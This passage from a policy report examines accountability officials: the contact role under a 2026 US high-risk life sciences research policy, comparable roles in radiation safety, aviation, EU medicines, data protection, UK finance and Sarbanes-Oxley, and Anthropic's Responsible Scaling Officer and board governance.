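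Suppose the virologist falsely answers "no", the contact suspects as much but signs anyway, and NIH pays out $2 million. If a court treats the whole grant as the government's loss, the university could owe $6 million before the other penalties. The contact might also be personally liable, since the Act covers people who knowingly cause others to submit false claims. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contact who signed applications without reading them would have a poor defence. But a contact who asked sensible questions and was told a convincing lie should be safe.

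The law therefore gives the contact good reason to ask questions and record the answers, but much less reason to worry about whether the experiment is wise, because an honest application is not fraud even if the project is foolish.

### How universities filled the earlier role

Universities chose different people as contacts for dual-use research. At Duke, the biosafety officer held the role. At the University of Pittsburgh, the contact appointed the review committee, which reported to the contact. Virginia Tech gave the job to the associate vice president who runs its division of scholarly integrity and research compliance.

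All of these choices make sense for an adviser. A biosafety officer knows the laboratories and can probably tell when a description of an experiment leaves something out. An associate vice president knows less about viruses but can reach a department head more easily. At Pittsburgh, the contact could choose people with the right expertise and would hear what they concluded.

Under the certifying duty, a biosafety officer who has helped a researcher plan an experiment would now vouch for the application that describes it. She may also be too junior to hold up a large grant, as some biosafety staff already complain. If the contact appoints the committee whose judgement she relies on, its members may hesitate to tell her that they missed something. The associate vice president has the rank to refuse to certify an application, but would need someone else to tell her when to do so.

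Virginia Tech's arrangement looks the safest of these for a signatory, provided the biosafety staff can reach the associate vice president directly. There is no evidence on which kind of contact catches more bad applications, because nobody has done the new job yet.

### Computational research

The policy treats computational research differently from laboratory research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even when that work produces models or software for designing new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. This term covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. When the government issued the policy, it had not yet published the lists of these countries, institutions and individuals.

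Suppose a biologist trains an AI model to propose changes that would help a virus escape antibodies. The ban does not apply to her, however many variants she designs. If she or anyone else seeks federal money to make one in a laboratory, the policy applies in full to that proposal.

The boundary is partly justified, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. It is also easier to police, since a laboratory needs materials, space and containment, while a model needs only computers. But a published design may be most of what a malicious person lacks, and that person is not going to seek federal funding to finish the work. Elsewhere, the policy includes this kind of danger, an "information hazard", among the possible harms to society.

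Research that is "not prohibited" may also not be exempt from the policy's other requirements. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and universities must evaluate all their life sciences research against its definitions. The biologist may therefore still have to attest that her project is harmless, and the contact to certify the application, even though the ban would not apply. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasizes this monitoring, but the policy asks the group only to monitor, and creates no contact or reviewer for purely computational work.

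The policy's requirements also depend on federal funding. A university with federal life sciences funding must report annually any potentially dangerous work that other sponsors pay for. A company with no federal funding does not have to report anything, but the policy strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect the company's eligibility for federal money later.

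### The government's case and the objections

The government's argument is largely about accountability. In material accompanying the policy, the U.S. Government describes the earlier rules as multiple, complex and subjective, and promises a single clear standard under which researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that the work is permissible. HHS quotes its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as calling the previous oversight weak and the new safeguards enforceable. Nextgov reports a similar argument from NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who also thinks some research is too risky to pursue.

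Scientists have objected to both the ban and its wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the policy defines the restricted research so broadly that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal says he would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparedness among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

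Even people who want stricter rules complain about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, as saying the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. It reports that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

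Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to assess, but the policy explicitly allows vaccines and other medical countermeasures. The worry about vagueness seems well founded, and it matters especially to the contact. Under a list, an application that named the wrong virus was false. But two competent virologists can disagree about whether a result is "non-trivially" likely under the new definitions, and each can sign her opinion truthfully, so it would be difficult to prove that either had lied.

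A cautious contact might then push researchers towards "yes" when in doubt, because a wrong "no" can lose the university five years of funding, while a needless "yes" means some paperwork for the researcher and perhaps a three-month review. The outside reviewers would get more projects, many of them harmless, but that might still be worthwhile if they could keep up. Mondaq's list of new duties suggests that universities will be busy too, because they must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, train researchers every year and monitor some work that the government doesn't fund.

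### What the guidance has to settle

The policy directs funding agencies to publish guidance on roles, responsibilities and review standards within 120 days, or by about 17 November 2026. NIH listed none on its policy page in early September, and no agency appears to have published any yet. It is therefore unknown how an agency will interpret "accurate and truthful", or whether it will give the contact any powers to go with the duty to sign.

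The guidance also has to settle which institutions need a contact, because the policy is inconsistent. One section requires a contact only at institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous, but another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. Under the second rule, a small college whose only federal grant is for a frog survey would need a contact and a five-member committee with the expertise to review research on altered pathogens.

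Paused projects also depend on the guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when the agencies have published the guidance and the third-party review body exists. The policy allows 90 days, until about 18 October 2026, to set up that body.

Universities must name their contacts and set up their committees within 180 days, by about 16 January 2027. If agencies meet the 120-day deadline for issuing guidance, universities would have two months to follow it. But the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days, so an agency could issue its guidance on the day of the universities' deadline.

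## What do other regulated fields require of a named official, and does personal liability help?

The contact has to certify and sign the virologist's application, but the policy gives her no power to stop the work, no budget and no protection from dismissal. Other fields provide each of these, though none provides all three in one post. Some also threaten the official with personal penalties, on the theory that people take more care when they have something to lose, but there is little evidence for this.

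| Role | What the law gives the holder | Who faces a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation safety officer (US hospitals) | Enough authority to stop unsafe operations | Mainly the hospital; the officer too for deliberate misconduct |
| Accountable executive (US aviation) | The final say over operations, and control of money and staff | Mainly the company; the rule sets no separate penalty for the executive |
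| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | No batch goes on sale without her signature | The company, and the Qualified Person, whom authorities can suspend |
| Data protection officer (EU) | Freedom from instructions, and from dismissal for doing the job | The organisation |
| Senior manager (UK finance) | A written statement of what she is responsible for | The firm and the manager |

### Radiation safety: authority that comes with the job

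US hospitals that treat or scan patients with radioactive material need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or their state. Under NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, the hospital's management must appoint a radiation safety officer who agrees in writing to be responsible for the protection programme. The officer therefore knows about this responsibility before any accident happens. NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep the signed agreement for as long as it holds the licence.

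Management must also give the officer enough authority, time and resources to find problems, start corrections, stop unsafe operations and check that the corrections worked. If the safety lock on a treatment-room door fails on a day with 30 patients booked, the officer can close the room at once, and the head of oncology can contest the decision only afterwards. Oklahoma DEQ's *Model Delegation of Authority* is a state regulator's template for a letter in which the chief executive confirms this power to the officer. Hospitals with several types of radiation use also need a committee to oversee them, but a committee can't meet every time an urgent problem such as a failed lock comes up.

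This design addresses the complaint of many biosafety staff that they understand a danger but can't act on it. The officer may delegate tasks to associates, but not her authority or responsibility. A qualified stand-in can cover for her for up to 60 days a year, so the hospital can't leave the post empty for long.

The main drawbacks are the salary of a qualified specialist and the treatments that an overcautious officer cancels. Management also chooses the officer, and this rule does not protect her from dismissal, although a separate NRC rule forbids retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns. Stop authority is easier to use in radiation safety than it would be in most research, because an instrument can measure a worker's dose against an annual limit, generally 50 millisieverts, while the virologist's committee has no comparable number.

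### Aviation: the person with the money answers

An official who has the power to stop unsafe work may not have the money to fix the problem. US aviation rules therefore place responsibility on the person who controls the budget. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015) requires an airline to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for their safety. The executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance, and directs action when it is poor.

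The FAA, which regulates US aviation, heard objections before it adopted the rule in 2015. The manufacturer Bombardier wanted companies to be free to divide the tasks among several executives. Three airline associations thought a safety manager was better suited to implementing the system, while the pilots' union ALPA supported a single executive. The FAA insisted on one identifiable person because this keeps top management involved in safety. But it let airlines divide the daily work among as many managers as they need, as long as those managers have direct access to the executive.

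The rule makes it hard for the executive to blame the budget. If mechanics ask for $3 million of replacement parts and the executive refuses, the executive also has to answer for the consequences. In a university, the dean turns down a request for better ventilation, but the safety officer has to explain the leak.

The drawback is that the executive also has to keep the planes flying, and she probably knows less about their condition than the mechanics do. To keep her informed, the rule requires that managers report to her regularly and that employees have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. A company that holds both the design and the production approval for an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of the employee reports every six months.

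The FAA extended the rule to manufacturers in 2024. Congress had ordered the change in response to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Before both crashes, Boeing already had a chief executive who controlled money and staff. An executive with that control can fix a problem, but still has to learn of it and want to fix it.

### Medicines: no signature, no sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times. This person must certify in a register that each batch of medicine complies with the law and the terms of the product's approval. The post normally requires at least four years of university study in pharmacy or a related science and two years of practical experience, so the company can't give it to a cooperative manager who lacks that training.

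A batch must stay at the factory or travel only under quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies it, according to the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on the job. If she is distracted or afraid, the medicine stays in the warehouse, whereas unsafe work continues when a radiation safety officer fails to act for the same reasons. She also answers for a specific numbered batch rather than for "quality" in general.

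Certification by a Qualified Person causes delay, and her signature rests largely on other people's work. The guidance lists 21 matters that she must ensure but may delegate, from supplier audits to tests of the finished product, and only three that she must ensure personally. Delegation seems unavoidable when the ingredients come from several continents. Someone who certifies 600 batches a year handles more than two every working day and can't inspect each factory herself. The guidance allows her to rely on the company's quality system, but she should have continuing assurance that the system is reliable.

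The Qualified Person, like the Responsible Official for select agents, answers for compliance and not for whether the work was worth doing. She may certify a batch that unexpectedly departed from the approved process if the product still meets its specifications and an assessment finds that the effect is negligible. But the company that holds the marketing approval keeps ultimate responsibility for whether the medicine is safe and works.

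The manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its named official unexpectedly, which at least gives the regulator a chance to ask why. According to National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026), a new directive and regulation are expected to replace the current framework and apply in full in late 2028.

### Data protection: independence without power

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes much further to protect the official's job. Articles 37 to 39 require a data protection officer in public bodies, and in organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator. The organisation may not tell her how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it, and she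 reports directly to top management.

A data protection officer does not carry her organisation's liability. The EU's data protection authorities explain in guidelines from 2017 that the organisation is responsible for complying with the law. Managers can therefore reject her advice, but the guidelines recommend that they record their reasons so that an investigator can later see who overruled her and why.

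Someone who has to warn her own employer may soften the warning to keep her job. The GDPR addresses this risk directly for data protection officers, and EU countries can add to its protection. In the 2022 *Leistritz* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Germany could require a serious reason for dismissing a data protection officer, even when the dismissal was unrelated to her duties, as long as this did not prevent the removal of an officer who could no longer do the job properly.

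The drawback is that a data protection officer can't stop anything. If she advises against a new advertising system, the company can still launch it the next day. The need for independence also limits who can do the job. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an officer has a conflict of interest if another of her roles involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. In 2020, the Belgian regulator fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

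An accountable executive on the aviation model could therefore never serve as a data protection officer, because the executive runs the operation and the officer has to be independent of it. Each role is useful for that reason, and an organisation that wants both advantages needs two people.

### UK finance: writing down who is responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise the people who had run the failed banks. A parliamentary commission complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had escaped by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* (2025) explains that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime was the response to the crisis and to that report.

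The regime started with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes its three parts. Regulators must approve people in the most senior roles before they start, firms must certify every year that staff are fit for other roles in which they could cause harm, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone. The two regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

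Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can penalise her under a "duty of responsibility" for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regulator has to prove that she failed to take them. Parliament originally intended to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016.

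The statements are meant to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Thompson thought the commission on the 2001 attacks had left the question of responsibility open. The drawbacks are paperwork and delay. FCA (2026) reports deciding 99.7% of applications within the legal limit of three months, but three months is still a long time to wait for a new head of risk.

### What did certification change in American companies?

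The largest test of personal certification has been in American financial reporting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Under section 906, an executive who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

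The cleanest studies use an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued that June, just before the Act. The order required the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. If investors learned something new from the sworn statements, share prices should have moved when executives signed.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant difference in market reaction between companies whose executives had certified on time and those whose executives had not. Beverly Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that among the 42 bank holding companies under the order, those that certified before the deadline gained about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than expected on the day, or $30 million to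 $60 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

The results may be compatible, since outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so a sworn statement might reassure them more. But 42 companies is a small sample. Both studies also measure what investors learned from a signature, not whether executives prepared the next set of accounts more carefully.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied behaviour more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can inflate their reported profits by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. They can also change how they run the business, for example by cutting research or offering December discounts to bring sales forward from January. Manipulation of estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions did the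 reverse.

This should worry anyone who wants an official to sign for one measurable thing. A December discount is legal and the executive can honestly certify it, but it may hurt the company more than an optimistic estimate would. However, the study compares periods before and after a package of reforms, so it can't show how much of either change came from certification.

Most of this research has the same problem. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved but that the evidence on causes was weak. Certification applied to nearly every listed company at once, so there was no similar group to compare them with. The clearest causal evidence on the Act is about the internal control checks in section 404, rather than certification, because the smallest companies were exempt from those checks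 at first. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below the exemption threshold and found that the requirement made reported earnings more conservative but lowered the market value of small companies.

The first major prosecution also showed how the threat of punishment can fail when it depends on what the official knew. Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was tried in 2005 over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, on charges that included false certification. All five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that they had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him on every count.

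Better evidence that personal liability can change behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers there who stood to lose their own property if their banks failed. New laws protected wives' property, but only in marriages that took place after the laws passed. Banks whose managers had married after the laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The date of a banker's wedding has little to do with his prudence, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But these bankers risked their household's wealth whenever the bank did badly, whether or not anyone could prove they were at fault, so they had much more to fear than a modern executive who might pay a fine after a five-year investigation.

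### Ten years of the UK regime

The official evaluations of the UK regime rely mainly on what firms told their regulators. The PRA's December 2020 evaluation reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that firms had taken the regime seriously, but that many struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Banks have little reason to criticise the regime to their supervisor, and neither evaluation had a comparison group. Still, managers might have complained more if they had expected the regime to be used against them.

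Regulators have imposed few penalties. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal briefing on the 2026 reforms, finds no cases under the duty of responsibility, and argues that the regime has clarified responsibilities without giving regulators the clearer way to pursue individuals that they wanted. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but they didn't need a map of responsibilities to identify him because the fine was for his own actions.

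The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is a better test. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly. The bank did not return to normal until December. The system came from Sabis, an IT company in the same Spanish group as TSB, which depended on many subcontractors. Abarca relied on Sabis's assurances that these subcontractors were ready, without making sure TSB had tested those assurances well enough.

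The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing adequately. It used a conduct rule for senior managers rather than the duty of responsibility. It held him responsible for failing to ask questions in his own area, much as Thompson recommends, and not for the whole disaster. The regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million four months earlier, nearly 600 times as much. Abarca's penalty came five years after the failure, which is slow for a regime meant to make managers more careful.

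A near-absence of cases could mean that the threat works, that officials can too easily show they took reasonable steps, or that regulators prefer to pursue firms, which have more money and settle sooner. The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In July 2025, the government announced that it wanted to halve the regime's burden. PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports that respondents to earlier consultations widely wanted a simpler regime but did not want to lose its benefits. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. One of them gives firms up to six months to tell the FCA about changes to statements of responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). If a bank reorganises its IT department in January, the regulator may not learn who now runs it until July.

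On 22 October 2026, the two regulators proposed larger changes. They would abolish the certification of less senior staff and let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking prior approval. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), the PRA would handle about 43% fewer applications, and firms would save about £2 billion over ten years. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need the PRA's approval. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027, and the changes partly depend on a bill now before Parliament.

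National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) reports that the roles needing only notification would include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee. Both are supposed to tell a board what its managers have missed, so it seems odd to reduce scrutiny of these roles. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may add some risk, according to the article. But the reforms keep named senior managers and their personal duties. After ten years, the government is mostly cutting the approvals and the annual checks on other staff.

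### Guilt by position: the Park doctrine

Under US food and drug law, prosecutors can hold senior executives criminally liable without proving what they knew. The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows a court to convict a manager of a misdemeanour if she had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The leading case is *United States v. Park*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975.

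John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration told him there were rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Park testified that his staff had told him a divisional vice-president was dealing with the problem. He also testified that he could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

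The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three, holding that prosecutors need not show that an executive took part in the violation or knew of it. But an executive can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent or correct it. That defense was weak for Park, because he could have hired more cleaners or closed the warehouse, and the trouble in Philadelphia had warned him that his system for keeping food clean did not work.

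Scrushy's defence would be much weaker under this rule, because ignorance is no excuse for someone who had the power to find out, so an executive gains nothing by avoiding bad news. The three dissenting justices worried that the judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park because of his position, without finding that he had been careless. That worry has grown as the penalties have become harsher. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large *Salmonella* outbreak, although they denied knowing that the eggs were contaminated. Prosecutors use the rule too rarely for anyone to measure whether it makes food safer.

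### Scapegoats, paperwork and empty posts

Critics of personal liability argue that it often falls on the person closest to the problem rather than the person who caused it. They usually cite the cases of two American security chiefs.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told the company they had taken data, which turned out to cover about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency ten days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

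Tim Brown was the senior security executive at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into government agencies and businesses. In October 2023, the SEC sued both the company and Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but allowed fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. Brown had spent two years as a defendant, and no court decided whether he had done anything wrong.

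Sullivan is a weaker example of a scapegoat than his supporters suggest, because the jury convicted him for hiding the breach, not for the breach itself. But others may have escaped liability. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, although trial evidence showed that he and Sullivan had exchanged messages about the hack. Brown's case fits the scapegoat objection better. Internal documents suggested that his own staff had described serious weaknesses, but his ability to get them fixed depended partly on budgets that other people controlled.

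Liability can also lead people to produce evidence of care instead of being careful. A security chief who might have to prove in 2031 that she took reasonable steps in 2026 has good reason to commission a consultant's report, even if she learns nothing from it. She may also avoid putting frank criticism in writing, because prosecutors can quote it. The SEC built much of its case against Brown on candid internal messages and presentations, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. In Britain, industry complaints that the regime focused too much on process helped prompt its reform, though they were mostly about certifying less senior staff.

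The fear that personal liability will leave posts unfilled has some support from India, which increased directors' liability for corporate wrongdoing in 2013. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, found that the change deterred people from serving, especially at companies that had a higher risk of litigation or paid directors little. So the companies that most needed a careful outsider had more trouble keeping one. A full-time safety officer might react less strongly than independent directors, who work part-time and can leave easily.

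### Should liability follow control?

Defenders of personal liability reply that these are objections to penalising the wrong people. In their view, it is fair to penalise someone who could have stopped the work and did not, or who could have paid for a repair and refused. An adviser who has neither power should answer only for the quality and honesty of her advice. The legal texts largely fit this principle, since the GDPR does not extend the organisation's liability to its adviser and the Park doctrine excuses an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation.

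The principle divides the blame sensibly in the case of the treatment room with the faulty lock. If the radiation safety officer knew of the fault and let the room stay open, she is at fault. If she closed it and the chief executive reopened it, the chief executive should answer for that. If the finance director had refused her request for a $40,000 replacement a year earlier, he should have to explain his refusal too. More than one person can be at fault, and none of them has to take all the blame for the accident.

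The reply is convincing about who should be liable, but it assumes that an investigator can tell who had control. Abarca was in charge of TSB's technology, but his supplier belonged to the bank's parent group, so he may have had less leverage over it than a customer normally has. An organisation chart would not show that. Executives can also arrange to have less control on paper than in practice, for example by giving a junior colleague the title while still directing the important decisions. Written statements of responsibilities help only if they match how people actually make decisions.

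Heavier penalties also wouldn't necessarily produce better decisions, even from the right person. The New England study suggests that people who control a risk and share its losses are more careful, but it can't show how large a fine would have the same effect on a salaried manager. The case for giving a safety officer stop authority, money and protection from dismissal doesn't depend on whether heavier penalties work, because an officer with those powers can shut a dangerous room whether or not she faces a fine.

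## Who answers for AI research today, in companies and universities?

Hospitals must give their radiation safety officer the authority to close a treatment room, but companies that develop AI have mostly decided for themselves who can stop work. The large American frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example of a company that makes one staff member responsible for its framework. Its competitors usually leave the final decision to a committee, the chief executive or a loosely described group of senior managers. In universities, much AI research gets no safety review except from the people doing it.

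### Six duties and a shared decision

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its framework, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties:

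- proposing changes to the policy as needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports that someone may have broken the policy
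- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

This job is broader than similar jobs in other fields. The virologist's contact can refuse to sign an application, but she has no say over budgets and doesn't decide what the rules mean. The duty to review contracts is unusual and probably useful. A salesperson who promises a large customer access to a model with weaker safeguards has made a safety decision, and reviewing the contract gives the officer a chance to catch it before the company is committed.

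Suppose Anthropic can't tell from its tests whether a new model would let a well-funded team develop a novel biological weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could help them today. The company's experts write up the evidence in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They send all three documents, the report, the criticism and their decision, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to choose directors.

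The policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, even over the chief executive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the February 2026 version in roughly this way, with veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust on big advances in capability. But the policy only implies the veto, so an officer who wanted to use it against the chief executive would first have to win an argument about the wording.

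The policy also doesn't explicitly give the officer authority to stop work. He approves decisions, which works well when somebody brings him one, but less well if a model starts behaving alarmingly halfway through a training run. He would then need the radiation officer's power to halt work immediately and discuss it afterward. He may well have this power in practice, since he is a senior executive and engineers would presumably obey him.

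If Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between Risk Reports, the next report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable, which makes the company accountable in Bovens's sense. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes how the company reviews models before deploying them internally, so the later account isn't the only safeguard.

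### The officer's other job

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist and one of the company's seven co-founders, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* described the change as putting a new person in charge of enforcement. Kaplan probably still holds the post. He was chief science officer as of October 2026, and Mowshowitz's February 2026 list of veto points includes the chief science officer, which makes sense only if the same person holds both posts.

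As chief science officer, Kaplan guides Anthropic's long-term research and oversees its foundation model development alongside other senior technical leaders, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). So he helps decide both what the company builds and whether it is safe enough to use. If he were a data protection officer in the EU, this would very likely count as a conflict of interest.

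He also has a lot of money at stake. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reports that he holds about 242.4 million shares in Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their wealth to charity, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because the remaining 20% would still be a fortune and people can also want more money for the charities they support.

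There is still a reasonable case for the arrangement. Someone who has spent years training these models will notice things in a risk assessment that a compliance lawyer would miss. Engineers also can't easily dismiss him, whereas many biosafety officers complain of being dismissed. In that respect he looks much more like an airline's accountable executive than a data protection officer.

But an airline's executive works under a regulator that can ground the fleet. The policy creates no second official at Anthropic who is independent of model development, so any independence has to come from the board and the Trust.

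### Who could remove him?

The policy doesn't specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can dismiss the officer, or whether dismissal requires a stated reason. Normally, a chief executive can reassign staff, and a board can tell the chief executive to do so.

Kaplan would be hard to remove because of his stake in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, explains that the seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the voting power over certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Kaplan therefore belongs to the group that elects some of the people who oversee him. This may make it easier for him to refuse the chief executive, but it also makes it harder for the board to discipline him. A successor from outside the company would have neither this protection nor this conflict of interest,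 yet the policy would treat them both the same way.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main counterweight. In its announcement that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined, Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. They hold no equity and are paid only for their time. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The other trustees named in the announcement are Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and works in global health. Together they have experience in health, national security, law and policy.

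The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Presumably it can't dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer either. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace some of them and hope the new ones did.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics, the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee. Mowshowitz, writing as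 thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, since a former central banker can ask good questions about a biological risk assessment but will need someone else to judge the answers.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's industry requires a Qualified Person to sign for every batch of medicine.

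### The person who interprets the rules

Kaplan's sixth duty, interpreting the policy, may matter most because so much of the policy depends on judgement. For example, Anthropic might argue that a model is acceptable because competitors' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, but the chief executive and the officer can approve it themselves if the role is minor. Because the officer interprets the policy, he helps decide whether anyone reviews his decision.

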